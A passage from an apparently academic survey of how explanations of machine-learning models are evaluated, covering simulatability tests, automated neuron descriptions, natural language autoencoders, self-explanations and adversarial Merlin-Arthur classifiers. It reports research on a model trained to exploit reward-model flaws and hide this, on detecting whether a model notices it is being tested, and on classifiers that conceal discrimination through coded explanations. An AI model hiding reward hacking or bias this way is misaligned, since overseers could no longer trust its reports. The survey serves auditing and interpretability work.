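The results with machine students did not carry over to people. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations, then asked them to predict the teacher's labels for 20 more reviews without explanations. Accuracy was 69% after attention explanations, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites the contrast with the machine results as confirmation that the automated test does not replicate a study of people. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could also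 edit the training examples and see how the predictions and explanations changed. They still did only slightly better than guessing in the test, and explanations didn't help them even when the model was linear. One likely reason for the difference between people and machines is that the machine students learned from hundreds or thousands of examples.

### Training the explainer to teach

Pruthi and colleagues proposed training explainers on this test, and Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues did so in *Learning to Scaffold* (2022). Their method has two nested steps. The inner step trains the student to match the teacher's outputs and explanations. The outer step updates the explainer according to how well the student then predicts the teacher on other examples, without explanations. An explanation that only encodes the label helps little, because the student doesn't have it during the test.

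The explainer combines the teacher's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and learns how much to rely on each head. On IMDB, students that learned from 500 reviews matched the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best fixed method and 91.5% with the learned explainer. With 2,000 reviews, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 92.8%, so the learned explainer's lead over the best fixed method shrank. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its lead was never more than 0.7 points.

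The learned explanations also looked more natural to people. They matched the words that annotators had marked in film reviews better than any fixed method's explanations did, and three volunteers ranked them first for photographs. Still, Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by such tests alone.

The ranking of methods depends on the teacher and student, which is one reason for caution. Integrated Gradients raised the BERT student's score by about a point in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment. In this experiment, with 1,000 reviews, it lowered the score from 83.4% to 81.8%, while attention averaged over all heads raised it to 85.7%.

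### Recipients that already know the task

Newer tests often use large language models as recipients. In *ConSim* (2025), the recipient receives a description of the task and examples of f's predictions with explanations, then predicts f's output for new examples without explanations. It learns from its prompt, so it needs no training for the test.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended these experiments and found that explanations usually made little difference. They chose test cases so that f was right in half and wrong in the other half, so a recipient that always gave the correct answer would match f 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes and had seen none of f's predictions. To score 70%, they had to share at least 40% of f's mistakes.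 A recipient can therefore agree with a model's errors without understanding the model, perhaps because some texts mislead any reader.

Replacing class names such as "surgeon" with "Class 0" stops the recipient from answering directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which name belongs to which number. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the recipient could not rely as much on its own judgement. The recipients had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

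Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two kinds of recipient directly in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using explanations of three language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Pointing out the most influential sentence helped GPT-5-mini predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage, raising its rate of exact matches by 13.8 points on average. This benefit did not carry over to students trained as Pruthi and colleagues had proposed. Only the models' own step-by-step reasoning helped consistently in both tests. But most of the benefit to GPT-5-mini remained when the reasoning came from a different model, so much of what it learned was probably about the passage rather than the model it was predicting.

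Withdrawing the explanation before the test has not become standard. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) gave their student attribution maps during the test too, and computed those maps using the finished translation. The best maps raised French-to-English scores by up to 35.9 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The gains are this large partly because the maps reveal some of the translation, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues treat the setting as an idealised one for comparing methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also supplies explanations for the unseen examples.

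### A definition of understanding

All these tests use prediction as a stand-in for understanding. Dylan Cope and Peter McBurney, who measure an explanation's effectiveness by the recipient's gain in understanding, try to define understanding itself in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*. They calculate it by multiplying five quantities:

- **Information:** the share of the information in the phenomenon that the recipient has.
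- **Compression:** the length of the shortest possible encoding of the recipient's relevant information, divided by the length of the encoding the recipient actually uses.
- **Integration:** tanh(r/s − 1), where r is the length of everything the recipient knows that bears on the phenomenon, and s is the length of the part that bears on nothing else.
- **Use:** the recipient's performance on tests that require knowledge of the phenomenon, with simpler tests counting for more.
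- **Self-report:** 1 if the recipient claims to understand, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Alice has 80% of the information about a lender's model. She stores what is relevant in 200 bits when 100 would be enough, so her compression is 0.5. Half of those 200 bits concern only the model, which gives an integration of tanh(1) = 0.76. If she scores 0.5 on the tests and says she understands, her understanding is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15. If her understanding was 0 before the explanation, the explanation's effectiveness is also 0.15.

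Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real recipient. The information and compression terms rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Finding that program would require ruling out every shorter one, but no general procedure can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. A file compressor can show that a short encoding exists, but not that it is the shortest. The tests are defined using AIXI, an ideal agent that makes perfect inferences from its observations, which is also not computable. Cope and McBurney say that both Kolmogorov complexity and AIXI need practical replacements.

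Multiplying the terms also has strange results. If Alice is too modest to say she understands, her score is 0, no matter how well she can predict the model.

The definition is still useful because it shows what a prediction score leaves out. The machine recipient matched f on 93.5% of the SNLI texts, but its word weights served only to predict f, so its integration and understanding would both be 0.

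For a test to be fair, Cope and McBurney also require that AIXI be able to get the best possible score when it has both the phenomenon and the recipient's background knowledge, but score 0 with only one of them. The test on which language models scored above 70% without seeing any of f's predictions fails this condition, because their background knowledge was enough to do well. A practical version would use questions that the recipient can't answer without knowing f, and would ask the same recipient before and after the explanation.

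## Language models as explainers and as recipients

The language models in the previous section were mostly recipients that predicted labels and answers. Language models can also write explanations, so both players in the prediction game can be models that communicate in ordinary English. The recipient's task may be to predict an output of f, as in the communication success rate, or to predict numbers inside f.

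### Describing a single neuron

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron in the network produces a number, its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

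1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these texts and their activations to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description and some new text to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation for each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

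Suppose the description is "words for dogs", and the new text contains these five words:

| Word | Predicted activation | True activation |
|---|---|---|
| puppy | 10 | 9 |
| spaniel | 8 | 7 |
| wolf | 2 | 0 |
| invoice | 0 | 4 |
| table | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 4. The squared differences from the average sum to 88 for the predictions and 66 for the true values, and the products of the paired differences sum to 66. The score is therefore 66/√(88 × 66) = 0.87.

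This is a high score, although the simulator predicted some activation for "wolf" and none for "invoice". If the neuron responds to paperwork in general, the description will do much worse on a business letter. If "receipt" and "refund" replace "puppy" and "spaniel", each with a predicted activation of 0 and a true one of 4, the score falls to −0.61. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted half of every true activation would score a perfect 1.

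Few real neurons scored as well as 0.87. OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147 on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activated the neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe. The combinations they found in that layer averaged 0.718. But the search adjusts each combination to fit the simulator's predictions, so it may find combinations that are easy to describe but that GPT-2 XL makes little use of.

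A stricter way to score an explanation is to replace the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because it took less compute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested whether neurons responded to all the texts that fitted their descriptions and to no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence of the kind described.

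Later methods test descriptions more actively. In SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht discuss, a language model writes new text to fit the description and then checks whether the activation rises. This can show that "words for dogs" is too broad, but it would never reveal the invoices. MAIA, an agent for vision models, designs its own experiments and revises its hypothesis after seeing the results. Research has also moved from neurons to the features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of learned components. Researchers often label these features in much the same way. Neuron descriptions are still in use. In November 2026, the online interpretability research library Neuronpedia (2026) announced a release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

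### Putting a whole activation into words

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a vector of thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they trained models at Anthropic to put the entire vector into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of f. The verbaliser reads an activation vector v and writes a message m of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor, R, sees only the message and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the average of

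‖v − R(m)‖²,

the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for messages that lead to better reconstructions, and the reconstructor learns from the same messages by ordinary regression.

This objective doesn't require the messages to be readable, and in some early runs they degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of f's input text. They then penalise the verbaliser for straying too far from the style of those summaries.

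The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of R) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector).

Initial training on summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. An NLA that scores 0.7 still has 30% of the constant guess's error.

To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the messages, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests the reconstructor used the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording.

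They also edited messages to see whether they could change what f did. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's message at the line break suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the message to be about a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in messages about a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for.

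The messages can help auditors. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide this. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the underlying cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the messages also contain many false statements about the text f has read, and the rate of these stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the messages for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

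### Good reconstruction, unreliable claims

An NLA can score well even if many of its specific claims are wrong. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took messages from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of these 1,517 changes clearly made the reconstruction worse. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share may be higher, but the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on each message's general subject.

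Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. The first result might suggest that reconstruction rewards truth, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the second is what one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right vector, whether or not the claim is true.

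*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will understand the messages correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every message, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The score would be the same, but a human reader would get the meaning backwards. The red and green cards in Lewis's game had the same problem.

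Denamganaï also tested what readers could learn from real NLAs. A language model had to pick out a true account of a conversation from a lineup that included eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. To account for clues in the lineup itself, Denamganaï repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation and used that score as a baseline. The gain is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the right evidence closes. NLA messages gave a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% for the transcript. Telling the right conversation from unrelated ones was much easier, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. The test used a single activation from near the end of each conversation, so it is harsher than an audit in which someone reads messages from many tokens.

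The messages can still contain information that f cannot produce in its own answers. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA messages about a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. The messages became more useful on all the tests over the first 100 training steps, but later became less useful for mathematics and historical periods while the reconstructions continued to improve. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the messages more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

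An NLA may also remain usable after f changes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of the original models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### Predicting what f would have done

Messages about activations have so far been little help in predicting how f responds to altered prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function that returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

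Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The NLA's messages usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the former caused the latter in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

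This result contrasts with the successful audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that hidden behaviours added by training are easier to find because they put concepts unrelated to the conversation into the activations. An ordinary mistake may depend on words already in the prompt, so finding them in an activation doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Models that explain their own answers

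The explainer can also be f itself. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of these expectations that the model's answers confirm. It excludes questions that the explanation doesn't settle, so a narrow explanation can have high precision. Generality, a separate score, measures how varied the remaining questions are.

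Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

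Part of that 80% may have nothing to do with the explanations, because people can often predict an answer without one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares predictions with and without explanations, as do Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The latter calculate

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

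If recipients are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 79% with one, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered questions mostly came from real records that differed from the original in one or two features. Five other language models acted as recipients. Every tested model's explanations helped the recipients predict its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points. But about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five recipients to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

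Longer answers are harder to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that its news summaries should include the key event. From this, a reader can predict that a summary will mention the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, but not how it will be worded.

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The improvement carried over to new kinds of prompts and brought the models roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8. Models trained to write open-ended explanations helped weak recipients but misled strong ones, because they often described effects wrongly but with confidence.

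### What a high score is evidence of

A high score is good evidence that an explanation helps predict f on inputs like those in the test. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can run f on an altered prompt doesn't need the prediction. Explanations are most valuable where no such experiment is possible, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether f detected that it was being tested without revealing this in its output. Nobody can check an explanation's accuracy directly in those cases, so auditors have to assume that explanations are as reliable there as in the cases they can check.

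Identifying the mechanism usually requires intervening in f. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A reconstruction test can't provide such evidence. If a message says that an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news, the two words may be enough for reconstruction, and the claim about the decision could be false without affecting the score. The rabbit experiment is stronger evidence because the edit changed what f wrote. It shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but it doesn't confirm everything the message says about the activation.

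A recipient may also do well because it shares background knowledge with the explainer. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to find the cause of a behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have led researchers to the right hypothesis sooner, but these cases don't show that its messages contained anything a capable model couldn't have worked out without them.

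Mayne and colleagues controlled for shared knowledge by replacing f's explanation with one from another model that gave the same answer. f's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two results are compatible because the outside explainers in Mayne and colleagues' study had not been trained on f's behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues gave the outside model the same training data as the model predicting itself. A model may therefore start with an advantage in predicting itself that an outside model can match after training on its behaviour. But the second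 experiment involved only two small models and yes-or-no predictions, so larger models might still have an advantage that such training could not remove.

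## Collusion between explainer and recipient, and the adversary that exposes it

In the games so far, the target model f existed before anyone tried to explain it. Some researchers instead build the game into the model. One network, the selector, picks out a small part of the input, and another network classifies the input from that part alone. The selector is the explainer, the classifier is the recipient, and together they make up f. This seems to ensure that the explanation is faithful, because the classifier sees only the explanation.

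### Models that show their evidence

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a pair on beer reviews. The second network had to predict the reviewer's rating of, say, a beer's appearance from the words that the selector sent. Nobody told the selector which words to choose. The two networks minimised

(rating error)² + λ₁ × (number of words sent) + λ₂ × (number of starts and stops),

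where λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. The last term favours whole phrases. The six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" cost 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ as one phrase in the middle of a review, while six words from six different places would cost 6λ₁ + 12λ₂.

Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 reviews whose sentences people had labelled by topic. Of the words sent for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that picked about as many words.

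*Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) sets up a related game for time series. The predictor f is a complex network that takes the whole input, and the explainer g is a linear formula that approximates f over a short stretch of time. Training penalizes f by λ times its squared distance from g, which moves f closer to g. The table shows results for vibration readings from machine bearings, in hundredths of the unit used.

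| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Linear model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 8.136 | 8.057 | 8.309 | 9.284 | 9.832 |
| Distance between f and g | 4.197 | 4.178 | 3.431 | 1.127 | 0 |

With λ at 10, the distance falls by 73% and the error rises by 14%. On share prices, the game reduces the distance by a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. The players cooperate openly in this game, since anyone can measure how far f has moved towards g and how much accuracy it loses by doing so. A selector and a classifier can cooperate in ways that are harder to notice.

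### A code of sea and sky

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes. The selector sends a patch of sea if the photograph shows a boat and a patch of sky if it shows an island. The classifier learns this code and is always right, but a person who sees only a patch of sea learns nothing about whether the photograph shows a boat.

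Collusion occurs when the explainer and recipient succeed through a private code. It can arise without anyone planning it, because training rewards any message that leads to the right answer. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the selected features are informative. For example, if the explainer selects the sea in an image, the recipient may be responding to that choice rather than to the sea itself, and the explainer's reasons for the choice remain hidden.

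*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) had already described this failure, calling it degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector sends the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. Yu and colleagues also looked for codes in the model from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. When they limited it to very short selections from descriptions of a beer's appearance, it tended to send colour words such as "yellow". Most of these descriptions begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to mean "positive" and others "negative". The model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. Yu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the code did not carry over to new reviews.

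This evidence is only suggestive, because colour may also affect how good a beer looks. But it exposes a weakness in the earlier check, because colour words occur in sentences about appearance, so a selector that used them as a code would still score well on topic. Collusion may also account for part of the earlier gap on SNLI, where the jointly trained explainer's messages worked far better for a machine than for people.

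### Giving the leftovers to an adversary

A code leaves the real evidence behind. Yu and colleagues therefore add an adversary that tries to classify each text from the words that the selector did not send. The selector pays an extra penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0),

where L_p is the recipient's loss, L_c is the adversary's loss and h is a margin. The penalty disappears only when the adversary does worse than the recipient by at least h.

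They tested this on descriptions of beers' appearance, with selections of about eight words. They also tried a selector that first predicts the label from the full text. Such a selector can use a code more easily because it knows what to encode. The table shows accuracy in per cent. A classifier that read the full text scored 87.1%.

| Selector | From the words sent | From the words left over |
|---|---|---|
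| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original, with adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Predicts the label first, with adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without the adversary, the selector that predicts the label first chooses eight words that classify the text as accurately as the full text does. But the leftover words do nearly as well, and better than those left after a random selection, so the selector was evidently leaving out the words that mattered. With the adversary, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but the selected words included much more of the evidence.

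This remedy has a loophole. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a set of four film reviews in which a code beats the adversary. A version of their example uses these reviews:

| Review | Class | Words sent | Words left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is truly good | Positive | good | the film is truly |
| The film is hardly good | Negative | the, good | film is hardly |
| The film is truly bad | Negative | bad | the film is truly |
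| The film is hardly bad | Positive | the, bad | film is hardly |

The selector adds "the" whenever the review contains "hardly", and the recipient then reverses the meaning of "good" or "bad", so the recipient is always right. The adversary can only guess, because each set of leftover words occurs once in each class. Yet "the" and "good" appear together in one positive review and one negative one, so someone who doesn't know the code can't infer the class from them. Wäldchen and colleagues do not expect this to happen often in practice, but any theoretical guarantee has to rule it out.

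### Two selectors making the same case

Another kind of adversary tries to misuse the code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses two selectors and a judge for each class. For the class "positive", one selector works on positive reviews and the other on negative reviews. Both send the judge words meant to show that their review is positive, and the judge has to work out which kind of review they came from.

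Suppose commas appear in 90% of both kinds of review, while "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the honest selector uses a comma to mean "positive", its rival can send commas just as often, and the judge can only guess. If the honest selector sends "delicious" whenever possible, the rival can do so in at most 5% of its reviews. If there are equally many reviews of each kind, "delicious" then comes from a positive review 89% of the time (40 out of 45). The honest selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

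Chang and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which words occur independently of each other within each class and the selectors choose each word separately. Words in real text depend on each other, since "good" means something different after "not". The proof also assumes perfect players and doesn't establish how much information the words contain if the players are merely competent.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

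Wäldchen and colleagues remove these assumptions. They borrow names from the Merlin–Arthur protocol, a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Merlin is an honest selector who sends a feature of the input to help Arthur, the classifier, name the right class. Morgana is a dishonest selector who sends a feature of the same input to make Arthur name the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who sent the feature and may answer "don't know".

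In the boat example, the players' strategies change in four stages:

1. Arthur has learned that sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana sends the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
2. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur starts answering "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Merlin's code no longer works, because Arthur can't tell Merlin's patches of sea from Morgana's.
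4. Merlin switches to features that appear in only one class, such as the boat itself. Morgana can't find a boat in a photograph of an island.

In training, Arthur minimises (1 − γ) times the loss on Merlin's features plus γ times the loss on Morgana's. A higher γ makes Arthur more cautious.

The theory relates two error rates that anyone can measure on test data to the quality of Merlin's features, which is usually impossible to measure directly. It uses these quantities:

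- **Precision, Pr(M):** the probability that another input containing the feature Merlin sent belongs to the same class, averaged over all inputs. With two equally common classes, sea and sky have a precision of ½.
- **Completeness error, ε_c:** how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, in the class where this happens more.
- **Soundness error, ε_s:** how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, again in the worse class. "Don't know" counts as an error for completeness but not for soundness.
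- **Relative success rate, α:** how good Morgana is at finding features that Merlin uses. Among inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for a class, α divides Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of that class, on inputs from the other class, by Merlin's rate on inputs that belong to it. If Merlin succeeds 90% of the time and Morgana 45%, α is ½.

Precision is hard to measure because a large feature of one photograph may never occur in another. Estimating precision would require a reliable model of all the images that could contain the feature.

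### Fish and fruit

The first theorem assumes that Morgana can search without limit. Merlin's strategy is fixed, and Arthur responds to it as well as possible. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. Then there is a set D′, containing at least 1 − ε_M of all inputs, within which Merlin's features determine the class with certainty.

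The proof starts by removing all the inputs on which Arthur fails. If two of the remaining inputs belonged to different classes but both contained the feature Merlin sends for one of them, Morgana could send that feature for the other, and Arthur would fail on it. That input would already have been removed, so no such pair can remain.

One might expect precision over the whole dataset to be at least 1 − ε_M as well, but Wäldchen and colleagues show that it can be much lower. Their counterexample has seven images in each class:

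| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six images | One fish each, all different | One fruit each, all different |
| One image | All six fruits | All six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B. This strategy fails only on the two crowded images, so ε_M is 2/14, or 1/7. But each fish appears in one image from each class, so its precision is ½. The features look informative only within D′, the 12 images with a single object. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the strategy would fail on 1% of images, and the features would still be useless on their own.

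The problem arises because the fish are spread out in class A and crowded together in class B. Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures this difference. Among the images that contain any fish, a given fish appears in one out of six in class A. Class B has only one such image, and it contains every fish, so the ratio is 1 to 1/6, or 6. For a whole dataset, each set of features gets a score, which is the highest ratio among its features in each input that contains any of them, averaged over those inputs. κ is the highest score that any set can produce, and in the fish-and-fruit dataset it is 6.

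### What the measured errors guarantee

The second theorem allows all three players to make mistakes. If B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, then

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B].

Suppose both errors are 0.05, the classes are equally large and Morgana is as good as Merlin, so that B and α are 1. If κ is also 1, the fraction is 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.05, and precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 10, the fraction is 0.5/(0.95 + 0.5) = 0.345, and the lower bound on precision drops to 0.605.

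| κ/α | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed precision | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.742 | 0.605 | 0.437 |

Useless features already have a precision of 0.5, so a guarantee of 0.437 does not show that the features are useful. The guarantee depends on κ and α only through their ratio κ/α, so a Morgana with a tenth of Merlin's success rate lowers it as much as a κ of 10. With κ/α at 10, lowering the error rates to 1% would bring the guarantee back to about 0.90.

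Average precision also sets a lower bound on how much information Merlin's features give about the class. Telling two equally common classes apart takes one bit. The features provide at least 0.53 bits on average when precision is 0.90, but the minimum is only 0.03 bits when precision is 0.605. Some explanations may be much worse than average. An average precision of 0.90 guarantees only that at least half of the inputs get a feature with a precision of 0.8 or more.

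The fish and fruit example shows why the formula needs κ. Both errors are 1/7, and with κ = 6 the theorem guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 0.5. Without κ, the formula would guarantee at least 0.71, which is higher than the true value.

Nobody knows how to measure κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of possible features in a single input. If the features are image patches of a fixed size, that limit is roughly the number of pixels, or 784 for a handwritten digit. With errors of 5%, a κ of 784 would make the guaranteed precision negative. If Merlin can send any set of pixels, the limit grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

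α can be a problem too. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset in which each image of one class has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number, and Merlin sends those pixels. The same pixels also occur in crowded images of the other class, but to find them Morgana would have to solve the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Arthur appears to be sound only because Morgana can't find the features that would fool him. An auditor who uses a weak Morgana could make the same mistake with a real classifier.

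### Can a biased classifier hide its bias?

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin and Arthur could hide that they were discriminating. The researchers trained Arthur on US census records to accept men and reject women. Merlin could send only one attribute per person, with a penalty β for sending "sex".

| Soundness required? | Penalty β | What Merlin sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminated openly |
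| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminated in secret |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminated openly |
| Yes | 10 | Other attributes | Accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

The second row uses the same kind of code as the sea-and-sky example. Everyone has values for both education and working hours, so Morgana can send a man's working hours and get him rejected. Once training required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin and Arthur could no longer both discriminate and hide it.

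Six common attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, failed a similar test. For each method, the researchers trained an ordinary network to predict sex while keeping the importance the method assigned to "sex" low. Every network was right at least 98% of the time, yet its explanations gave "sex" little weight. The best accuracy without access to the attribute was 75%.

Before the main experiment, the researchers had removed marital status and relationship, which are closely related to sex. When they put these back, Merlin and Arthur achieved an accuracy of 71% under the high penalty, mostly by using "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, because a value such as "husband" reveals a person's sex. The adversary forces Merlin to use informative features, but people still have to recognise when one of those features is a proxy.

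The theory does not cover causes either. In one widely used image collection, water is a strong predictor of boats because the boats are nearly always on it. A Merlin trained on those images could send water as a feature with high precision, and Morgana could do little to expose this. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that any feature Merlin sends is probably either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. A strange feature may therefore help people locate a bias in the data, provided they notice that it is strange.

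### Testing the bounds on handwritten digits

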